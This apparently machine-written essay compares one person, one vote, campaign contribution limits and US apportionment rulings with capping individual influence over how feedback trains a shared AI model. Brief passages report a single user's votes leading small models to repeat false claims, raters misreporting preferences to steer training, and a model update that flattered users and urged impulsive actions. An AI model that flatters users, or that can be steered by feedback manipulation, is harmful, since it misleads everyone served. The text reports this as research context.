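# One person one vote and contribution limits as precedents for capping influence over AI

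## How one person's influence on a shared outcome can be capped

An influence cap is a rule limiting how far any one person can move an outcome that many people share. Democracies rely on two of them. Equal vote weight, often called one person, one vote, gives every voter the same say in choosing a representative. Contribution limits set a legal maximum on what one donor may give to a candidate, party or committee. An AI model's behaviour is also a shared outcome, because the developer adjusts the model partly using people's judgements of its answers and then serves the adjusted model to everyone. A developer or a legislature could cap one person's influence on the model too, and the history of equal vote weight and contribution limits offers some evidence about how such caps work and how people get round them.

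A district gets one representative, and the users of an AI model mostly get the same model, whatever each person wanted. Someone who wants a different result from everyone else therefore gains by taking more than a fair share of influence, whether by voting twice, donating a fortune or rating answers hundreds of times. Everyone else has to live with the result, so they have reason to push back, and the result drifts towards what the people with the most money or time want.

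### Two political caps

Votes have equal weight when each voter may cast one ballot and the state draws districts of roughly equal population, so that a ballot in one district elects about as large a share of the legislature as a ballot in another. Apportionment, the division of seats and voters among districts, matters because two people can each have one vote and still have very unequal influence. Alexander's *Money in Political Campaigns and Modern Vote Dilution* describes the system that Georgia used in statewide primaries until the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1963. The state tallied votes by county and gave each county a number of units that was not in proportion to its population. One resident of rural Echols County had as much influence on a nomination as 99 residents of Fulton County.

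A contribution limit is looser than one person one vote, because people can give any amount up to the ceiling, or nothing. When Alexander, a law professor, was writing in 2005, federal law let one person give a candidate up to $2,000 for the primary and another $2,000 for the general election; the figure has risen since. A donor who gave the full $4,000 still gave 200 times as much as a supporter who gave $20. The limit narrows the gap between donors without closing it, and Alexander complained that candidates still gave their attention to people who could write the largest cheques and persuade others to do the same.

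### How people's judgements train an AI model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The developer then uses human judgements to adjust the model to give better answers. These judgements come from raters, some of them paid and others ordinary users. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Hypnosis* that developers often rely on both. A paid rater typically picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, while a user is more likely to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single answer. The records of these choices are called preference data.

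Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses preference data in two steps. In the first, the developer trains a separate program, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. The usual formula, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out, depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

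Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

In the second step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is a number the developer chooses. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by half a point, the higher-scoring one ends up about 1.6 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 150 times as likely when β is 10. A small change in the scores can therefore cause a large change in behaviour,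 and raters don't control how large it is.

Direct preference training adjusts the language model without using a reward model. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Another, KTO, uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs.

Whichever method a developer uses, the change goes into the one set of parameters that produces answers for everybody. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and it went to all users, including those who had never rated an answer. OpenAI concluded that several changes that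 had each looked beneficial on their own had together weakened the main signal that held this behaviour in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It began a full rollback three days after the update had reached everyone.

No single user caused that episode. In experiments on small open models, however, Hillel and colleagues found that one ordinary user's prompts and votes could lead a model to repeat false claims to everyone, even when most of its training feedback was benign. It is unclear whether the same would happen to a much larger commercial model, trained on far more feedback and protected by unpublished filters.

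### Strategic misreporting

Strategic misreporting means reporting a false preference to change the result. Suppose three raters compare four answers to the same prompt, two at a time, and an answer earns a point each time a rater prefers it to another. Ana ranks the answers A, B, C, D from best to worst. Ben and Chloe both rank them B, A, C, D. If all three are honest, B wins by a point. But Ana can see that B is the only real rival to A, so she reports that C and D are both better than B.

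| Answer | Points if Ana is honest | Points if Ana misreports |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

A now wins. Ana told the truth about A and B, the comparison she cared about, and lied only about answers that had no chance of winning. She made six comparisons, as many as Ben and Chloe, so giving every rater the same number of comparisons would not have stopped her. If the developer had shown the raters only A and B, B would have won by two to one, and Ana could not have changed that by lying.

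This way of scoring is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, and reward models come close to it. Halpern and colleagues show that if a reward model could score every answer independently and learn from unlimited comparisons, the formula above would rank answers exactly as the Borda count does. Real training meets neither condition, so Ana's arithmetic would be less exact in practice, but she would still have the same incentive.

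Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that dishonest raters can manipulate two published methods for learning from raters who disagree. With one of these methods, in the worst case, a single rater can leave the group with a model that is almost worthless to it by exaggerating a preference about some feature of the answers that nobody, including the rater, cares about. The proofs use simplified raters and show that such manipulation is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

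A method is incentive compatible if no rater can do better by lying, whatever the other raters report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a fully incentive-compatible method with k raters delivers at most 1/k of the benefit the group would get from the best possible model, or a tenth with ten raters. This limit comes from an old voting theorem, under which a rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

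Researchers therefore often settle for approximate incentive compatibility, a guarantee that misreporting can raise a rater's own satisfaction with the finished model by at most a small stated amount. If that amount is small enough, raters have little reason to work out a clever lie. The guarantee takes the other raters' reports as given, so it does not cover a coalition of real people who agree on what to report. It also does not cap influence. A training method that obeyed one fixed rater and ignored the rest would meet the guarantee perfectly, because nobody could gain by lying, yet that rater would have all the influence.

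### Four questions to ask of any cap

A ballot, a cheque and a thumbs-up have little in common on the surface. Four questions make their caps comparable:

- Who counts as one person?
- What quantity does the cap limit?
- How does the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's inputs into one result, combine them?
- Which routes of influence stay outside the cap?

Election officials identify voters by keeping a register, and campaigns identify donors by recording their names. For a thumbs-up, the natural unit is the account, but one person can open several. Computer scientists call the use of such fake accounts a Sybil attack. Privacy rules make counting people harder. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates thumbs feedback on its commercial products from user and customer IDs before using it, and it does the same for consumer accounts.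 That protects users, but a developer that wanted to limit each person's total would have to count before separating the feedback from the IDs. Some "voters" may not be people. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, written principles guide the comparison of answers, so *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats each principle as a voter.

Voting has the simplest cap, since each person casts one ballot per election and apportionment keeps the ballots close to equal in weight. Campaign law limits the dollars each donor can give each candidate per election. A cap on feedback to an AI model could limit the number of ratings a person submits, the weight that training gives them, or the change they produce in the finished model. A person limited to ten ratings a month could still have a large effect on the model, because a strong later training step can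 magnify a small difference in scores.

Officials add up votes, and anyone can check the sum. Campaign contributions also add up, but no fixed rule turns the total into votes. Raters' feedback on an AI model is combined by a statistical fit, which can behave in ways a vote count would not. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) discusses a result of this kind for linear reward models, which score an answer by adding up weighted features. Even after the best possible training, such a model can give the higher score to an answer that every rater thought worse. How developers prepare the data also matters. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce split judgements to the majority's choice before training, so a 51 to 49 split looks unanimous in the data. OpenAI says that user feedback is one of several reward signals it uses, and that their relative weights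 shape the result.

Every cap leaves some channels of influence open. A voter with one ballot may still campaign and persuade. A donor who has reached the limit may turn to independent expenditure, which is campaign spending not coordinated with the candidate it helps. A rater may publish text that ends up in a model's training data. In AI training, much of the influence outside the capped channel belongs to the developer's own staff, who write the instructions for raters and choose which answers to show them. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of one answer to the set can shift the scores even if no rater has changed their mind. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company may also use data from its employees' work with internal versions of its models.

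### The limits of the analogy in current law

The analogy between votes, donations and ratings has to be tested at each of these four points. Even the step from votes to donations is contested. Lawyers mostly analysed large donations as questions of free speech and corruption, which is why Alexander argued for treating them as a modern form of vote dilution. The step to AI feedback is larger, because constitutions give citizens a right to vote, while a developer is usually a private company that decides whose feedback to collect and may discard any of it.

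No country appears to have a law that limits how far one person's feedback may move an AI model. The nearest rule in Europe requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. The official form has a section on user data, where Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company trained on user interactions and describes where they came from. The form has no question about how much any one user contributed.

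China has gone further and set standards for the rating process itself. The State Administration for Market Regulation's draft *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024) requires an arbitrator to settle disagreements among raters and bars anyone from holding several roles in the same task, so raters cannot settle disputes over their own ratings. These rules do not limit how many ratings one person may supply. The agency's final version, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 as a recommended standard.

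## Arguments for and against giving people equal influence

Whether a government or a developer should limit one person's ratings depends on what is wrong with unequal influence. Philosophers and judges have debated this question in relation to votes and campaign money. Nearly all of them now accept equal votes, but they disagree about whether citizens should also be equal in other ways of swaying a result, such as making speeches or paying for advertisements.

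### Equal votes and equal influence

In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes two meanings of political power. A person's impact is the difference they can make alone, by voting one way or the other. Their influence also includes the difference they make by leading others to believe or vote as they do. A newspaper owner and a reader who each have one vote in districts of equal size have the same impact, but the owner has far more influence.

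Equal impact is a weak standard. A citizen silenced by a censor still has one vote, so equal impact gives no reason to object to censorship. It doesn't even rule out dictatorship, because private citizens under a dictator are equally powerless. *Having Enough of a Say* makes a similar complaint about political equality in general. If equality is all that matters, it argues, giving nobody a vote is as good as giving everybody one. It proposes instead that each person must have enough of a say, a standard it calls political sufficiency, and argues that this can also justify one person, one vote.

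Dworkin also rejects the stronger standard of equal influence. One possible reason to object to a Rockefeller's political influence is that nobody should have much more influence than anybody else. To test this, Dworkin imagines a society that has shared out wealth fairly, where some citizens still have more influence because they have studied harder or because others admire how they have lived. If unequal influence were wrong in itself, that society would have to curb these people too. Dworkin sees no reason to, and concludes that the real objection to the Rockefeller is his unjust fortune, which also lets him buy the power to protect it. He adds that citizens who took equal influence seriously would have to stop persuading others once they had reached their equal share of influence, even about matters of justice.

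Some citizens are more persuasive than others, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants influence to be exactly equal. This problem doesn't undermine donation limits, which restrain rich donors but not persuasive speakers. Dworkin's argument also imagines a society with a fair distribution of wealth, which no real society has. Someone could accept his whole argument and still want to limit the use of unjust fortunes in politics until those fortunes are gone.

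### Fair chances and social rank

The political philosopher John Rawls gave a more direct argument for limits in his 1981 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*. He holds that political liberties must have what he calls fair value, meaning that citizens who are similarly gifted and motivated should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and reaching office, whatever their economic and social class. This allows a gifted speaker to have more influence than a dull one, but it does not allow a rich donor to have more influence than an equally able and committed poor person just because of the money.

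Rawls allows campaign limits under three conditions. First, they must not restrict the content of speech. Second, they must not put an undue burden on any political group. He thinks a ban on large gifts meets this condition, but closing public places to speakers might not, because poorer groups often have no other way to be heard. Third, the limits must be sensibly designed for their purpose, so a limit becomes unreasonable once people know of an equally effective one that is much less restrictive.

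Other philosophers think that unequal influence wrongs people regardless of the decisions it produces. Thomas Christiano holds that justice requires equal resources for influencing the decisions a society makes in common. In *The Pecking Order*, Niko Kolodny argues that if some people have more power over the laws that bind everybody, the rest have a lower social rank, even when the laws are good. On this view, a donor's influence seems worse than a speaker's, because listeners can weigh and reject the speaker's reasons but cannot reject what a donor tells a senator over dinner. The difference is smaller when the donor's money pays for advertisements, since voters can dismiss those too.

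The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Political Quality* (2000) that unequal influence, like any inequality, expresses disrespect only if disrespect produced it. Equal respect doesn't entitle people to equal incomes or equally quiet neighbourhoods, and he sees no reason why influence should be different. Kolodny's argument is harder to answer this way, because it concerns the power some people hold over others, whatever motive produced it.

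### More votes for the educated, more money for debate

John Stuart Mill argued against equal votes in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought almost every adult, including women, should have a vote, but that educated people should have more than one. He reasoned that a vote gives power over other people, so competence should count, and he proposed to judge it by signs such as a university degree or a skilled occupation. He rejected wealth as a qualification in itself, and he did not want the educated to have enough votes to outvote everyone else. Estlund calls schemes of this kind epistemic plural voting.

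Estlund grants that some citizens may judge political questions better than others, but he opposes giving them extra votes because no test of who judges justice best would be acceptable to every reasonable citizen. Mill's use of occupation as a test shows the difficulty, since a Victorian labourer would hardly have accepted banking as evidence of good judgement about wages. Michele Giavazzi has defended a milder version, knowledge-based restrictions on voting, arguing that voters owe each other some accountability. *Second‐Order Political Equality and the Limits of Civic Accountability* (2026) replies that such restrictions favour one idea of what voting is for over others that citizens may reasonably hold.

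Estlund rejects extra votes but accepts some extra influence for people with money. He separates input, the amount a person puts into politics, from influence, that person's share of the total. Suppose two citizens each spend $10 on politics. If one then spends $30 and the other $20, the second citizen's input has doubled while their influence has fallen from 50% to 40%. Estlund thinks more input usually leads to better-informed decisions, so the second situation may be better for both. He compares a debate in which one side speaks for 60 minutes and the other for 50 with a debate in which each side gets two minutes. The shorter debate is equal, but an onlooker would learn much less from it.

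He does object to very unequal influence, because people who can tilt the system in their own favour often will, which makes decisions worse. He suggests that people who spend more on politics could pay a surcharge that funds other people's participation. His argument for allowing some inequality is strongest where equality would require reducing everyone's influence to a very low level. It also assumes that extra spending adds to what voters know, but a tenth showing of the same advertisement adds very little.

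### Equality and corruption as legal grounds

American courts have mostly avoided this dispute by judging campaign finance limits on whether they prevent corruption. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on gifts to candidates and struck down limits on campaign spending. It held that preventing corruption, or its appearance, could justify a limit, but that equalizing citizens' voices could not. The Court called the idea of restricting some speakers to strengthen others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", which protects free speech.

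What a limit can cover depends on the reason for it. A politician can repay a large gift with a favour, so preventing corruption is a good reason to limit gifts. It is not a reason to stop candidates from spending their own money, because they can't bribe themselves. Giving people equal influence is a reason to limit both gifts and candidates' own spending.

Rawls called the *Buckley* decision dismaying. He argued that rich people can dominate an election without bribing anyone, by backing politicians who already share their views. He also thought the Court had contradicted itself. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), which required states to draw legislative districts of equal population, the Court had said that each citizen should have an "equally effective voice" in electing legislators. Rawls wrote that if the Court meant this, *Buckley* must sooner or later give way.

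Alexander compares large gifts to diluted votes for the same reason. He thinks the districting cases rejected concentrated political power in general, and that badly drawn districts were only the form it took at the time. He argues that money now gives people with access to it something like extra representatives. Legal limits didn't prevent this. George W. Bush raised $271.6 million from individuals for the 2004 primaries, in which he faced no serious opponent, about 57% of it in amounts of $1,000 or more.

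The weak point of the comparison is the difference between impact and influence. Georgia's county unit system gave a rural ballot more impact than an urban one without needing to change anyone's mind. A donation doesn't change how votes are counted and works only if it changes what voters or politicians do. Alexander's argument therefore requires the Constitution to protect equal influence as well as equal votes. The "equally effective voice" passage supports him, but the rulings concerned the size of districts.

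For a time the Court came close to accepting equality as a justification without calling it that. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990) it upheld a ban on using corporations' general funds for certain election spending, partly because corporate wealth had little to do with public support for a corporation's ideas. Justice Scalia, dissenting, called this a "New Corruption". The economist Christoph Vanberg agreed that the Court had quietly endorsed a form of equality. He pointed out in *"One Man, One Dollar"?* (2005) that even in *Buckley* the Court had predicted that, with gifts limited, a candidate's money would normally vary with the size and intensity of the candidate's support. The Court overruled *Austin* in 2010, and American legislators can no longer safely rely on equality as a justification.

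The Supreme Court of Canada took the other side in *Harper v. Canada* (2004). Stephen Harper, who later became prime minister, had challenged limits on election advertising by people and groups other than candidates and parties. They could spend up to $150,000 nationally, including at most $3,000 in any one district. The Court upheld the limits by six votes to three. The majority accepted that Parliament could stop wealthy people from dominating the debate and drowning out others, without requiring scientific proof that they would. The dissenters objected that the national limit was too low to pay for a single full-page advertisement in the country's main newspapers, an objection that resembles Estlund's two-minute debate.

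Constitutional wording explains part of the difference between the two rulings. Canada's Charter of Rights expressly allows reasonable limits that a free and democratic society can justify, so the Canadian judges could accept that the law restricted speech and then weigh the reasons for it. The First Amendment has no such clause. But the courts also disagreed on substance, since the Canadian court treated equal participation as a reason that could justify restricting some speech, while the American court refused to consider it.

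### Do limits make money follow public support?

Vanberg (2008) tested *Buckley*'s prediction about money and public support with a model. In it, advertisements can prove some facts about a candidate, such as military service, but not others, such as whether the candidate secretly plans a subsidy for a special interest. An advertisement costs a fixed sum, which the candidate's supporters share equally. If it costs $100,000 and nobody may give more than $1,000, a candidate needs at least 100 willing donors to run it, however rich they are.

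A contribution limit helps voters only under two conditions. First, candidates with hidden faults must be the ones who depend on a few large donors, so that the limit keeps them from advertising and an advertisement becomes a sign of a better candidate. Second, the hidden facts must matter more to voters than the facts that advertisements reveal, because voters learn fewer of the advertised facts when fewer candidates can advertise.

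Vanberg couldn't observe candidates' hidden faults directly, so he looked for their effect on votes. If candidates who depend on large gifts are worse, voters who inform themselves without relying on advertisements should tend to reject them, and these candidates should do worse than others who spend the same amount in similar districts. He found the opposite in well over a thousand races between challengers and incumbents for the House of Representatives from 1992 to 2000. When the share of a challenger's money that came from individual gifts above $200 was 20 percentage points higher, the challenger's vote share was about two points higher. For incumbents, a 14-point increase in the share of money from such gifts went with a vote share about 0.6 points higher.

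Vanberg suggests that large donors may be good at spotting popular candidates, in which case a tighter limit would reduce funding for the candidates voters prefer. But a limit of $1,000 per election already applied throughout the period, so the result is evidence against a tighter limit and little evidence about having no limit. An earlier study of North Carolina, where the limit was $4,000, found that legislators whom political insiders rated as more effective were better at raising small gifts. Vanberg's model also leaves out donors who give in order to get favours. Rawls's case for limits doesn't depend on the condition Vanberg tested, because a poor citizen can have an unfairly small chance of influencing an election even if rich donors back the popular candidate.

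### Applying the arguments to a shared AI model

Dworkin's distinction between impact and influence fits raters well. A rater's impact is how much their own ratings change the model, and their influence also includes the changes they cause by persuading others to rate as they do. Limiting the weight of each person's ratings would restrict impact but leave people free to persuade others, much as equal votes do. His point about dictatorship also applies, since a developer that ignored all feedback would treat its users equally while its staff kept all the power over the model.

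The free-speech objection is weaker against caps on influence over AI than against limits on campaign contributions. A developer that declines to count someone's hundredth rating doesn't stop that person from saying anything to anyone, and the First Amendment restricts governments rather than companies. But if a law forced developers to adopt a cap, they could still claim that it interferes with their own speech.

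Estlund's worry about cutting everyone down to a low level applies more strongly where few people rate answers. If a million people rate answers, a limit of ten ratings each still allows ten million ratings. For a language with only 50 raters, the same limit allows 500, and the model may get worse for everyone who speaks it. Vanberg's question also applies, because counting people instead of ratings improves the model for its users only if heavy raters want something different from what others want. A developer could check this by comparing heavy raters' choices with those of a random sample of users.

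**Expertise.** Mill's argument is more persuasive for medical answers than for elections. Dworkin separates questions whose right answer depends on what people want from questions where it doesn't. Whether a city should build a baseball stadium or an ice rink depends on which one people would use, so a vote is a good way to decide. The safe dose of a drug for a child doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Doctors have also passed examinations that nearly everyone accepts as relevant, so Estlund's objection to ranking citizens by wisdom has much less force here.

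A standard result in the theory of group decisions even gives the right amount of extra weight. If a question has two equally likely answers and raters make their mistakes independently, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A doctor who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, so the doctor outweighs five laypeople but not six. Laypeople often share misconceptions, so their mistakes aren't independent and the doctor should count for more than the formula gives.

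Medical expertise gives a doctor no special claim to decide how bluntly a model should talk to a dying patient, or whether it should discuss assisted suicide. Many medical answers involve both factual questions and value judgments like these, and a single thumbs-up doesn't separate them. A developer could ask doctors to judge accuracy and a wider group to judge tone. Estlund allows experts to hold more power in particular posts if a democratic process has authorized the arrangement, but no such process has authorized a developer's choice of experts.

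An election gives a voter who barely cares the same weight as one whose livelihood depends on the result. Donations do reflect how much people care, but they also reflect how much money people have. The number of ratings someone submits has a similar fault, because a person who submits 300 may care deeply or may just have free time. Asking raters how strongly they feel would encourage exaggeration, since anyone who wants more weight can claim to feel strongly.

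A person's stake in a question is easier to check than how strongly they feel about it. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues, against Kolodny among others, that people can relate as equals even when those with more at stake have more votes. By that reasoning, blind users could have extra influence over how a model describes images. The case for extra influence is good when the group is easy to identify and the question affects almost no one else. It is weaker on abortion or immigration, where everyone would claim a special stake.

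**People who never rate.** Many philosophers think equality requires an equal opportunity for influence, so citizens who choose not to vote have no grounds for complaint. *Political Equality of What?*, the abstract of a University of Melbourne talk listed on PhilEvents, challenges this view with an example from Australia, where voting is compulsory. From 1962 to 1983, First Nations citizens had the right to vote but, unlike other citizens, no duty to. According to the abstract, this made them unequal because they had less influence on elections despite having the same opportunity.

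Most people affected by an AI model never rate it, and many have no opportunity to. For example, a tenant may receive a letter that a landlord wrote with the model's help, but have no way to rate the model. Limiting the influence of the most active raters would not give the tenant a say. A developer that wanted the views of people like the tenant would have to ask for them, for instance by paying a random sample of the public to take part.

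Personalizing models removes some of the need to cap influence. A city that can afford only a stadium or a rink has to choose one, but a model can write formally to one user and casually to another, so users don't need to agree on style. A person whose ratings change only their own version has no influence over others to cap. Personalization helps less when an answer affects someone else. If a user asks for help writing threatening messages to a former partner, the partner's interests count as well, and letting each user choose their own rules would leave the partner out. The developer also has to decide what new users get before they have expressed any preference, and how much anyone may change it. If ratings given to a personalized version also train the shared model underneath, people who submit many ratings still affect everybody.

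## Equal votes: the apportionment rulings and what they left uncontrolled

Between 1962 and 1964, the US Supreme Court required electoral districts to have equal populations, a rule judges could check against census figures. Within a decade, every state had redrawn its legislative districts to comply. The rule limits how much the weight of a vote can vary between districts, but it puts almost no limit on where mapmakers draw the boundaries. In recent years, the Court has largely stopped policing that choice.

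### Four rulings

State legislators usually drew their own districts, so members from overrepresented areas had little reason to change them. Tennessee and Alabama had kept the same lines since 1901 and Delaware since 1897, according to *Reynolds v. Sims*, a short history from the American Institute in Taiwan. Meanwhile, people had moved to the cities and suburbs. Federal judges mostly refused to intervene because they regarded districting as a political matter.

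*Baker v. Carr* (1962), a suit by Tennessee voters, ended that refusal. The Supreme Court held that federal courts could decide whether unequal districts violated the Constitution, but it did not say how equal districts had to be. The encyclopedia article *Reynolds v. Sims* reports that voters soon sued in more than thirty states. In *Gray v. Sanders* (1963) the Court struck down Georgia's county unit system, and its opinion made "one person, one vote" a legal phrase. Because a statewide primary has one winner, Georgia only had to add up the ballots to comply.

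*Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964) concerned districts for the US House of Representatives. The Atlanta district had 823,680 residents and Georgia's smallest had 272,154, yet each elected one member. The Court held that Article I of the Constitution, under which "the People" choose the House, requires one person's vote to be worth as much as another's, as nearly as practicable.

Four months later, in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Court required both houses of every state legislature to represent equal numbers of people. This time it relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection of the laws. The case came from Alabama, where the 1960 census figures for the lower house included these:

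| County | Residents | House seats | Residents per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock | 13,462 | 2 | 6,731 |
| Henry | 15,286 | 2 | 7,643 |
| Jefferson | 634,864 | 7 | 90,695 |
| Mobile | 314,301 | 3 | 104,767 |

In the Alabama House, a resident of Bullock County had about 16 times as much representation as a resident of Mobile County. The disparity reached 41 to 1 in the state Senate, where Jefferson County, which contains Birmingham, had one senator and so did Lowndes County, with 15,417 people. Districts with 25.1% of the state's population could elect a majority of the Senate, and counties with 25.7% could elect a majority of the House.

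Alabama's constitution required the legislature to reapportion seats by population every ten years. The legislature ignored this requirement for six decades, and voters had no practical way to force it to comply. Citizens could not put a law on the ballot themselves, and a constitutional amendment needed the approval of three-fifths of each house before it could go to voters. When a federal court threatened to act in 1962, the legislators proposed a new Senate with one member per county. Senators representing 19.4% of the population would have held a majority, a smaller share than before.

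The legislators defended this plan by pointing to the US Senate, where every state has two members whatever its size. The Court rejected the comparison because the federal arrangement was a compromise among sovereign states, while a state creates its own counties. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres." Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented in all six apportionment cases the Court decided that day. He argued that the people who wrote and ratified the Fourteenth Amendment never meant it to govern state apportionment.

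One of the six cases tested whether voters could choose to give up equal votes. In a referendum, a majority in every Colorado county had approved a state senate with unequal districts. The Court struck down the plan by six votes to three, holding that a majority cannot vote away an individual's right to an equal vote.

### The deviation test

To apply the rule, a court needs a number that shows how unequal a map is. It gets one in three steps:

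1. Divide the population by the number of districts. The result is the ideal district size.
2. For each district, subtract the ideal size from the actual population and divide by the ideal size. The result is that district's deviation.
3. Subtract the lowest deviation from the highest. The result is the total deviation.

Suppose the ideal district size is 100,000 people and the actual districts range from 95,000 to 104,000. The smallest district deviates by −5% and the largest by +4%, so the total deviation is 9%. If the same share of people votes in both, a ballot in the smallest district carries about 9.5% more weight than one in the largest, because 104 divided by 95 is 1.095. The test uses only the two extreme districts, so one badly sized district can give an otherwise equal map a large total deviation.

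In two 5–4 rulings announced on the same day in June 1983, the Court set very different limits on the population differences it would tolerate in congressional and state legislative districts. In *Karcher v. Daggett*, it struck down New Jersey's map of 14 congressional districts, which had an average population of 526,059. The largest district had 3,674 more residents than the smallest, a total deviation of 0.6984%.

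Under *Karcher*, a person who challenges a congressional map must first prove that a good-faith effort could have made the districts more equal in population. A Rutgers University political scientist had designed an alternative plan for New Jersey, and a version of it before the legislature had a population deviation of 0.4514%. Moving whole towns between neighbouring districts would also have reduced the differences. If the challenger succeeds, the state must prove that each significant difference was necessary for a legitimate goal. New Jersey said that it wanted to preserve the voting strength of racial minorities, but it could not show that this goal required those differences.

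The state also argued that its deviation was smaller than the error in the census, and so amounted to zero. The Court answered that the census was still the best count available and that any other cut-off would be arbitrary. It also feared that legislators would aim for whatever deviation the courts tolerated. There was some evidence of this in New Jersey, where the speaker of the lower house testified that he treated 1% as the limit for any plan worth serious consideration.

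*Brown v. Thomson* (1983) allowed state legislative districts to vary much more in population. A map with a total deviation under 10% normally needs no justification, and a state with a larger deviation must show that the map serves a reasonable policy without departing too far from equality. Wyoming's lower house had 64 seats for 469,557 people, so equal districts would have had 7,337 people each. Niobrara County had 2,924 residents but got a seat because the state constitution required one for every county. The total deviation was 89%.

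The Court upheld that seat because Wyoming had followed the policy since statehood and applied it to every county, with no sign of favouring any group. But the voters who sued had challenged only Niobrara County's seat, and the total deviation would still have been 66% without it. The ruling is therefore weak support for a map as unequal as Wyoming's.

Later cases have narrowed the distance between the two standards a little. In 2012 the Court accepted a West Virginia congressional map with a deviation of 0.79%, because the state wanted to keep counties whole and move few people between districts. In Georgia, Democratic legislators drew state districts with a total deviation of 9.98%, treating the 10% line as an allowance for protecting their own party. A federal court struck the maps down, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2004. The Georgia case suggests that the fear in *Karcher* that a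 tolerance would become a target was reasonable.

### Whom to count

The deviation test depends on whom a state counts. Every state counts all residents, including children and noncitizens, who cannot vote. Suppose two districts each have 100,000 residents, but one has 75,000 eligible voters and the other has 50,000. Their deviation is zero, yet a ballot in the second district has one and a half times the weight of one in the first.

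Two Texas voters objected to state Senate districts that had similar populations but unequal numbers of eligible voters. The districts' total deviation by population was 8.04%, within the 10% allowance, according to Justia's *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016). Among eligible voters it was about 40%, according to The Texas Tribune (2016). The two voters wanted the Court to require equal numbers of eligible voters in each district, which would have moved power towards rural areas.

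All eight justices ruled for Texas. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg based the majority opinion on "history, precedent, and practice", as ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rejects challenge to use of total population* reports. She also reasoned that people who cannot vote still have a stake in what legislators do, as children do in decisions about schools. The Court has still not decided whether a state could count eligible voters instead of total population.

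A state can draw districts with equal numbers of residents, so that each legislator serves the same number of people, or with equal numbers of eligible voters, so that each ballot has the same weight. It can do both only if eligible voters make up the same share of residents in every district. Developers who wanted to give equal weight to groups of users would face a similar choice between counting everyone who uses a model and counting only the people who rate its answers.

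### Where the money went

Equal districts changed how states divided money among counties. Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder (2000), in *Equal Votes, Equal Money*, studied payments from state governments to the local governments in about 3,000 counties. For each county they calculated an index of representation: its legislative seats per resident divided by the seats per resident in the whole state. A county with an index of 1 had its fair share of seats. They compared payments before the rulings (1957 and 1962) and after them (1977 and 1982).

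Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder found that before the rulings, overrepresented counties received more state money per person, even after controlling for poverty, income and turnout. By around 1980 this advantage had mostly gone. Counties that gained representation saw their share of state money rise, and the relationship had the same direction in 47 of the 48 states studied. They estimated that equal districts shifted about $7 billion a year from formerly overrepresented to formerly underrepresented counties, and the published version (2002) gives the same figure.

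The design is persuasive because the Supreme Court forced the change on the states. A county that was popular with state officials might have had both extra seats and extra money, but it could not have chosen to lose the seats. Comparing each county with itself over time also controls for lasting features, such as being rural, that could affect both representation and money.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers wrote that doubling a county's representation raised its payments per person by almost 20%, but their estimate implies an increase of about 12%. It links the logarithms of the two quantities with a coefficient of 0.17, and 2^0.17 is about 1.12. The $7 billion figure is also rough. In the working paper's calculations, underrepresented counties gained about $7.1 billion and overrepresented counties lost about $4.4 billion, but the two amounts should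 match if the total stayed the same, as the researchers assumed. The payments also made up only about 20% of state revenue, and nobody has traced where the rest went.

Earlier studies had found little or no effect, and many scholars concluded that the rulings hardly mattered to policy. Most of those studies looked at each state's total spending. Democratic cities and Republican suburbs had both been underrepresented, so their new legislators often cancelled each other out in arguments over the size of the budget. Ansolabehere and colleagues also found no significant effect on total payments, but the rulings did change how the money was divided among places.

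### Equal weight and equal power

Some counties in New York State kept their old towns as units instead of drawing new districts, and made representation proportional by giving the representative of a larger town more votes on the county board. Under this system, called weighted voting, a representative's share of the votes can differ greatly from their power over decisions.

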